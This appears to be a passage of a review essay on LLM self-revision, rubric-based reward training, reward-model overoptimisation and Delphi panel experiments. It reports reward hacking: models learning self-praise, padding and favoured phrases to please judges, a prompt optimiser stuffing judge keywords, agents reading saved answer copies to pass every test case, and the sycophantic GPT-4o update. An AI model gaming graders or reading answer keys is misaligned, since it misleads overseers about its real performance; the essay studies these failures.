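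Claude and the people started level, so the difference between them can't come from how many answers they had left to fix. But the people may have benefited just from working through the question twice. Tao and colleagues tested that possibility for the models by having them answer again without seeing their first response, which worked about as well as revising. They report that revision never did significantly better, but their results contain an exception on a set of questions about the order of events, where Claude scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without.

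Revising more than once didn't help much either. The researchers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with up to five passes in three setups. A model revised its own latest answer, saw other answers it had written independently, or saw an answer from the other model. Almost all the gain came in the first revision. The other model's answer helped only if that model was the stronger of the two. This is a little surprising, because the two models made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions, so the weaker one was sometimes right when the stronger one was wrong.

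The models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. Part of the problem was finding a better answer. When they were told their answer was wrong, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B picked the right one only 17% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 41% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time.

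GPT-4o did no better than guessing, at 33.4%, but its overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5% because it almost never changed an answer that had been identified as right. This is a reason to be careful with experiments where a perfect checker reports whether each answer is right. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy then climbs toward 100%, as the formula predicts when h is zero. But on a four-option question, someone who knows nothing about the subject can also reach 100% by ruling out one option at a time.

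On a more subjective task, rereading made the models less accurate. People and models read 908 film reviews and guessed the score from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. On the second pass, the average squared error fell by 18% for people but rose for all five models, including by 29% for Claude. The prompt had asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged needless changes. A prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

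Self-correction sometimes works. In the system described in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their own work fixed more answers than they broke. Over successive rounds, however, they got worse at recognising right answers among those still being revised. We should expect this if a model stops revising the answers it accepts, because the right answers that remain are ones it has already misjudged.

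*The Self-Verification Cliff* suggests how much a reliable check would help. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each competition maths problem. At least one solution was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 41.9%. A perfect checker would have raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points with the same solutions.

### Feedback that is always correct

In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, each of 1,000 problems has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. The table shows the share of answers that passed at the start and after four revisions. The last column shows results when the model was told after each attempt which items it had missed.

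| Model | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

A model that writes good first answers isn't necessarily good at using feedback. GPT-5 had the second-highest starting score of the 34 models tested, but with feedback it finished well behind DeepSeek-R1.

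Much of the improvement came from learning the marking criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist without being told which items it had missed. The results with feedback are weaker evidence about quality than those without it, because the model was revising directly against the items used to score it. The marker was also a language model, GPT-4.1, so some of its feedback may have been wrong.

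Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided unreliable judges by setting requirements that a program could check. In one type of task, models had to write a text of an exact length that contained certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported the word count, how many words to add or cut, and any missing phrases. Other tasks required particular words in particular positions, or restricted the number and length of sentences. Each of the nineteen models could revise a text up to eight times, and the loop stopped as soon as a draft met every requirement.

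The best current models can use this kind of feedback almost perfectly. Average success was 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, while the lowest average was 17.4%, for Qwen3 1.7B. Among smaller models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B met the exact-length requirements 79.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3 32B. Llama also beat three other small models by at least 42 percentage points when given the same starting drafts, so better first drafts don't explain its lead.

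The loop stopped at the first success, so it could never break a successful text, and h was zero. With a constant r, every model would eventually approach 100% success, but many got stuck. Depending on the type of task, 79–90% of failed runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft, and 49–71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. These texts had reached a fixed point while the program was still reporting exactly what was wrong.

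Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the conversation history was keeping the models stuck. They took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. The table shows how much deleting the history changed the results, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
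| Next draft escapes the repetition | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next draft changes length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next draft is closer to the target length | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Text eventually meets every requirement | +10.8 | +5.0 |

Deleting the history made the next revision much better but had far less effect on the final outcome. Even without the history, Llama eventually succeeded in only 21.7% of these runs and GLM in 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes lowered the chance of escape by as much as 61 percentage points, and it usually made little difference to final success.

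All of these tasks measure compliance with narrow rules. Nobody rated the writing, and a model can hit a target of exactly 300 words by cutting a useful sentence.

### Revision guided by tests

Repeated revision has some of its best results in programming, because running a program gives the model new information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works well on tasks with reliable external feedback. It found no successful case on general tasks where the feedback came only from a prompted language model.

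Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, had seven models write short Python programs. If a program failed its tests, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times. All seven models improved on both sets of problems, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one and 16.0 to 30.0 on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most:

| Repair round | Problems solved | Share of remaining failures fixed in that round |
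| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.8% | – |
| 1 | 86.8% | 64% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 38% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6% |

If Gemini had kept fixing 64% of its failures in every round, it would have solved more than 99% of the problems. The rate dropped because Gemini fixed the easier bugs first. Across the models, about 77% of errors involving undefined names were repairable, compared with about 45% of errors in which the program ran but gave the wrong result.

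Some problems may be beyond a model, however much feedback it gets. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts. A failing program was 36 times as likely to be fixed if another initial attempt at the same problem had passed. For 38–49% of the programs that were never fixed, the model returned the same wrong program on all ten attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models trained to reason step by step kept improving for longer than others, though they also struggled to fix logic errors.

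In these loops, error messages from the tests help the model find its mistakes, which raises r. The loop also keeps any program that passes, so no later revision can break it and h is zero.

New information can lower accuracy when there is no such check. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing solutions by a Mistral model that was much worse at them. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. A checker that rejected only those 114 changes would have raised accuracy to 90.2%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, because Llama's solutions were usually right and Mistral had few right answers to lose.

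Tests provide this protection only for the behaviour they cover. In Arimbur's experiment, the tests that guided the repairs also determined the final score, so a program that passed them but failed on other inputs would still have counted as correct. The share of programs that were fully correct may therefore be lower than the pass rates.

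## Training and prompt tuning against a fixed judge

In the loops described so far, the judge's scores changed the text but not the model. In training, developers use the scores to change the model, so whatever the judge scored highly becomes more likely in every later answer. The judge also scores far more attempts in training, with about a million answers in one of the experiments below, compared with half a dozen drafts in a typical revision loop.

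*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the first curve of overoptimisation in this kind of training. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models trained on its verdicts served as judges. As training moved the writing model further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the judge's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose and then fell. At the same KL divergence, training was less far along this curve than best-of-n. Larger writing models gained less from training but overoptimised about as much, and a penalty on KL divergence didn't measurably help.

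The curve for the large reward model's score has a simple form:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the judge's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model.

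### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have begun to train models for open-ended tasks against rubrics instead of a single overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way to answer medical and science questions.

Every question comes with its own weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets only those worth 5 and 2, its reward is 0.7. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely.

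The main model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. When the weak judge was wrong, it was usually too generous.

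Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of each new gain was real. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three outside models rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three outside models reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

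| Subject | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

Medical runs with 14B and 32B versions of the model showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the weak judge wrongly credits ten new criteria in every interval, by chance, while real gains fall from 15 criteria to 5 as the model runs out of things to improve. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%.

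HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at the end. So the weak judge caused overoptimisation, but the model lost only about a fifth of its earlier gain.

The judges' mistakes were mostly ordinary lenient marking. For example, when a criterion asked for a recommendation and the reason for it, a judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. Judges also inferred points that the answer never stated, or accepted a related fact in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind hardly differed between judges or during training.

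The weak judge's score didn't show when to stop, because it was still rising at or near the end of each run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require outside judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. In the medical runs at all three model sizes, stopping when the likelihood levelled off left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the weak judge's score was highest.

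Showing the model the rubric helped far more than any of this training. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical criteria, while the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the criteria in its prompt. As in Lee and colleagues' checklist experiment, much of the score seems to depend on knowing which points the grader checks.

### What the rubric leaves out

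A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still push a model in the wrong direction if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model that had trained with the strong judge. They had the three panel models compare its answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

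The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. That fits the rubrics, which put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that a good answer mentions, but not every way an answer might be padded, misleading or subtly wrong. Over training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. These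 are correlations, and nobody has retrained the model on a more balanced rubric to test whether the problem goes away.

A better judge reduced this damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 alone fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The size of the decline also depended on the questions. On HealthBench questions, the panel's overall rating of the medical model trained with the strong judge fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

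The comparison without the rubric was not entirely neutral. The judges' instructions were to rate conciseness separately and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style. Also, no doctors compared the answers.

The panel consists of language models, so it may share blind spots with the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members and the training judges with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. On an agreement scale with a maximum of 100, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the panel was no more accurate than the strong training judge. When those two disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the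 15–21% of "exploited" credits in medicine were probably legitimate. Panel error is a less plausible explanation for the rise to 65% under the weak judge, although each setting had only one training run.

Current models still write rubrics that can be exploited. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score well on each rubric. These answers made unsupported claims and scored at least as well as an honest answer in 8% of cases for Opus 5's own rubrics, and in up to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's.

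One question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence provided no such probability scored 36.

The exact rates are uncertain. On a harder set of 45 questions, three checkers put the exploitation rate for the same answers at 33%, 67% and 76%. Nobody trained a model on these rubrics, so the study doesn't show whether training would teach a model to exploit the same flaws.

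### Which biases training finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at what training finds by adding one known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature

The feature that earned the bonus was a favoured word or phrase, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with each of these four biases, once on medical questions and once on following instructions, making eight runs. Because they knew the size of the bonus, they could track the ordinary score separately. That score comes from a language model with biases of its own, but on a small sample it differed from the scores given by two of the researchers by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0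 to 1.

They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had pushed the reward clearly above the ordinary score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. The exact step depends on the thresholds, so they tried twelve combinations and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs exploited the bias:

| Bias | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
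| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Favoured words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Favoured words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm tone | Instructions | Never | – |
| Three-part layout | Medical | Never | – |

All eight biases raised the score by the same amount, but one took seven times as long to appear as another, and two never appeared. An audit that measured only the increase in score would have rated all eight equally dangerous.

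One possible explanation is the odds ratio, which compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers before exploitation starts. Suppose self-praise appears in 20 of 100 good answers and 32 of 100 bad ones. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for good answers and 32/68 = 0.47 for bad ones, so the ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53.

Training makes all the features of good answers more common, including those that don't make the answers better. If good answers end warmly at least as often as bad ones, warm endings can spread along with real improvements. More answers then receive the judge's bonus for warm endings, which spreads those endings further. Self-praise came mostly with bad answers, so each step toward better answers made it rarer, and the bonus for self-praise took much longer to overcome this effect.

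The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. Within each kind of task, the three biases appeared in the order their odds ratios predict, which had a 1 in 36 chance of happening in both tasks by luck. The pattern holds less well across tasks, since favoured words had a higher ratio in the instruction runs but appeared later there. How often the model initially used a feature may matter as much as its odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the biases went unexploited because those features were rare in those tasks.

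Once the model began to exploit a bias, the favoured feature usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the layout spread. For the favoured words in medical answers, a bonus of 0.3 delayed the start of exploitation to step 133, and a bonus of 1.0 brought it forward to step 70.

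On separate tests of the skill that the model was supposed to be learning, every exploited bias did harm compared with training on the ordinary judge:

| Reward during training | Instruction-following test | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for favoured words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for three-part layout | 27.3 | – |
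| Bonus for warm tone | – | 43.2 |

Self-praise hurt performance the most on both tests, although models took the longest to learn it. The medical models trained with a bonus for favoured words or a warm tone were still slightly better than before training, so a model can exploit a bias and still improve.

A general test can fail to detect the damage at all. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model trained on the ordinary judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge rewards some of the same patterns.

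Developers may be able to spot such a pattern in their training logs, even without knowing the bias. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. It found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that looked at each stage of training separately missed three of the six. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem shows only when nearly every answer ends that way.

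### Changing the criteria at every step

A trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" can earn credit on many questions at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by randomly leaving out part of each rubric. The judge still counts as fixed under the definition used here, because the rule for choosing criteria never changes.

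The first experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and without the remedy. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model in medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

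Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table gives Sonnet's average score over steps 400–600, next to the highest score the model without dropout reached at any point.

| Subject and model size | Peak without dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
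| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline, especially in science, but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row, stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. The peaks are slightly overstated because each is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but that can't explain gaps of 10 points or more in science. Finding the peak requires an outside judge, and the researchers used Sonnet only for occasional checks because it costs 20 times as much as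 GPT-4o-mini.

The medical gains may be mostly luck. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the 4B medical model was trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The largest science model's 7-point gain is more convincing because it is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

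Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being absent, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. They report that this beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain was for the 4B medical model, and in the other pair of runs for that model, dropping similar criteria together scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

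### Answers that grow from round to round

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, judges which is best, trains on its own judgments and repeats the process. The judge therefore changes along with the writer instead of staying fixed. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) explains why answers tend to get longer. If the model prefers long answers, training makes it write longer ones, which become the candidates for the next round.

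In that paper's version, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely training has made the model to produce it. The answers with the higher reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a penalty on length, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

Using a separate reward model as the judge doesn't prevent answers from growing longer. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports training a 7B model over three rounds with such a judge. By the third round, the model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its win rate on a standard comparison had risen quickly, but was only 12% after correction for length. Adding a length penalty to the training improved the model without making its answers much longer.

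Training against a judge can also make answers shorter. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the training pairs. In one attempt, the average answer shrank from 237 characters to 75. The researchers then used only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters, but the model's answers were still too short. The judge also favoured a colloquial style, which tends to be brief, so training for that style shortened the answers too. Combining the preference training with ordinary training on example answers helped when the proportion was right. Too much ordinary training restored the length but weakened the style.

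*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, as GPT-4 judged it, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Prompt tuning in a contract-review system

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have another model rewrite its prompt, keeping the versions that score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes running such loops for months on systems that review contracts and code.

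One of them is the defect-finding system mentioned earlier, whose share of accepted explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. The system had to flag problem clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The prompt optimiser found these keywords without being given them, and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of them.

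The test sets used to score explanations this way seem to have had fewer than 20 cases each. If so, 23.1% must mean 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be a share of 5, 10 or 15 cases, so the two figures cover different numbers of explanations. Wahi gives no figure for precision. The case is good evidence that a prompt optimiser can find a judge's quirk unaided, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

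Holding back some test cases doesn't protect against tuning that exploits a judge's favoured keywords. On Wahi's largest set, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains suggest that the improvement was not just overfitting to the tuning cases. But a language-model judge marked both groups, and favoured keywords would have raised its scores on new cases too.

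A loop can also exploit faults outside the judge. In another project, the optimiser was tuning a judge of code quality to agree with reference scores from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error against the reference scores still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the broken prompt. In a third case, a data error had labelled a contract without its mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt because following them counted as a mistake.

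Wahi's remedy is to let simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. Wahi discovered one of these checks by accident. A faulty test case required the system to flag a full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine review would do, yet some runs passed all 47 cases because the agents had found and read saved copies of the answers. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

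### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People often blame the sycophancy on this reward alone, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

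OpenAI had changed the judge by adding a new reward and reducing the influence of an old one that had been limiting the new one's bias, so this was not a case of a fixed judge gradually becoming less reliable under optimization. Whether a reward with a known quirk is harmful may depend on the other rewards it is combined with.

The checks before release failed partly because they measured something close to the new reward. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but a model that flatters people can be expected to do well in such a trial. OpenAI's automated tests also had good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy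 before each release, and to let concerns like these block a launch even when user trials go well.

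## Delphi trials: agreement and accuracy over rounds

Dalkey's 1968 almanac experiments at RAND show how far a panel's agreement can outrun its accuracy.

RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer about 20 questions per experiment in groups of 11 to 30. Besides the number of telephones in Africa, they estimated how many suicides the United States had reported in 1967 and how many women were serving in the marines at the end of the Second World War. In the basic procedure, the median and quartiles were the only feedback, so any improvement had to come from luck or from what someone in the group already knew.

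The highest of the first answers to a question was often 10,000 times the lowest. Dalkey therefore measured errors as ratios, so that estimates of half and twice the true figure counted as equally wrong.

### Agreement rose more than accuracy

Between rounds one and two, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and stayed equally accurate on 80. Accuracy therefore improved in 64% of the cases where it changed. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, a split this uneven would have happened less than one time in a hundred. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many questions improved as worsened.

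Accuracy improved only slightly, while the answers moved much closer together. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of this narrowing happens between the first and second rounds.

In round one, agreement was some indication of accuracy. The average error of the groups rose in proportion to the spread of their answers, although spread was a poor guide to the error on any single question (the correlation was only 0.26). In round two, groups that had narrowed their answers to a given spread were less accurate on average than groups that had started with that spread. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. Their growing agreement, like a rising judge score in a revision loop, made the improvement look larger than it was.

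### How a panel's answer can improve

Moving toward the median brings panellists' answers closer together, but that alone doesn't make the median more accurate. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their first answers are 30, 60, 80, 90 and 100, so the median is 80. The table shows three ways they might revise their answers after seeing that median.

| | Round one | Everyone adopts the median | The two lowest move halfway | One of them crosses the median |
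| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panellist A | 30 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Panellist B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Panellist C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Panellist D | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Panellist E | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| **Median** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| **Mean** | 72 | 80 | 79 | 82 |

If everyone adopts the median, the panel agrees completely, but its median is still 20 too low. The average panellist's error falls from 28 to 20 because A and B were far off and have moved closer. Dalkey's students improved a lot as individuals, and he attributed much of that to people with extreme answers moving toward the median.

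If A and B move halfway to the median and the others keep their answers, the median again stays at 80 because nobody has crossed it, but the mean rises from 72 to 79. Dalkey called people who kept their answers holdouts and people who changed them swingers. He compared them using a type of mean because it reflects shifts that leave the median unchanged. When the swingers move toward the group, the group's mean moves toward the holdouts' mean, which is 90 here.

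That helps only if the holdouts are closer to the truth. If the true value were 40, the same revisions would increase the error of the mean from 32 to 39.

In Dalkey's data, the holdouts' first-round answers were usually closer to the truth than those of the swingers or the group as a whole. This may be because people who know something about a subject are less willing to change their answers. But the holdouts' answers also tended to be near the median, which is usually more accurate than most individual answers, so they may not all have known more.

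Holdouts don't account for all of the improvement. If the swingers only moved toward the group, the group's mean would approach the holdouts' mean without passing it, and a group that was less accurate than its holdouts would stay that way. But the number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 in round one to 125 in round two.

Dalkey also found that among students whose first answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. In the example, B and E are both 20 away from the median, but B is 40 away from the truth and E is right. On average, someone in B's position would move more than someone in E's, although neither has seen the true value. If B moves from 60 to 85, as in the last column, the median improves.

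He compared the two influences to physical forces, one pulling answers toward the median and the other toward the truth. The pull toward the median was so much stronger that it almost hid the other. He suggested that seeing the group's answers leads people to use knowledge they hadn't used the first time, but his data couldn't show how this happens. Testing this requires experiments that control what each person knows and sees.

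Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull of the median by instead telling each student only what percentage of the group had given a lower answer, so that there would be no median to copy. He planned to test this later.

### When another round makes the answer worse

Groups whose first median was very accurate tended to get worse, like the strongest briefings in Ling and colleagues' experiment. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a median that is exactly right can't improve, and some is probably regression to the mean.

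Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on questions where the group is already accurate, which requires some way to recognise them. Combining the spread of the answers with the group's confidence looked promising. Students in several experiments rated their confidence or competence on each question, generally from 1 to 5. Individual ratings were little use, because students who rated themselves highly weren't more accurate than the whole group. The group's average rating was more informative. When it was 3 or higher, the median answer was typically off by a factor of 1.15 if the answers were close together and nearly 5 if they were most spread out.

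Extra rounds may not improve accuracy. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered questions over four rounds, and their answers were most accurate in round two. The students also exchanged reasons for their answers, so either the extra rounds or the reasons may have caused the decline after round two.

A second experiment tested whether sharing reasons helps. Students whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain it, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before round three. From the first round to the third, the whole group's median improved on 8 of 20 questions and worsened on 11. A control group that saw no reasons improved on 6 and worsened on 4. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that reasons help. Dalkey cautioned that the students had only exchanged more opinions, and that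 facts might have had a different effect.

He also checked whether people improve just by thinking again. In two experiments, students answered a second time without seeing the group's answers, and then a third time after seeing them. A control group in the first experiment saw the group's answers both times.

| Group | Round one to two: better / same / worse | Round two to three: better / same / worse |
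| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback before round two, a day's wait | 9 / 2 / 9 | 6 / 8 / 6 |
| Feedback before both rounds | 8 / 7 / 5 | 5 / 11 / 4 |
| No feedback before round two, half an hour's wait | 4 / 9 / 7 | 9 / 6 / 5 |

Neither group improved without feedback. Dalkey's figures show that only one group improved after receiving it, although he writes that both did. The other got better on six questions and worse on six. With 20 questions per group, these experiments alone can't establish much about feedback.

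The best result in the series came from an experiment in which thirty students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. After feedback, the group's median improved on 10 questions and worsened on one. The experiment had no control group, so it's unclear how much the format contributed.

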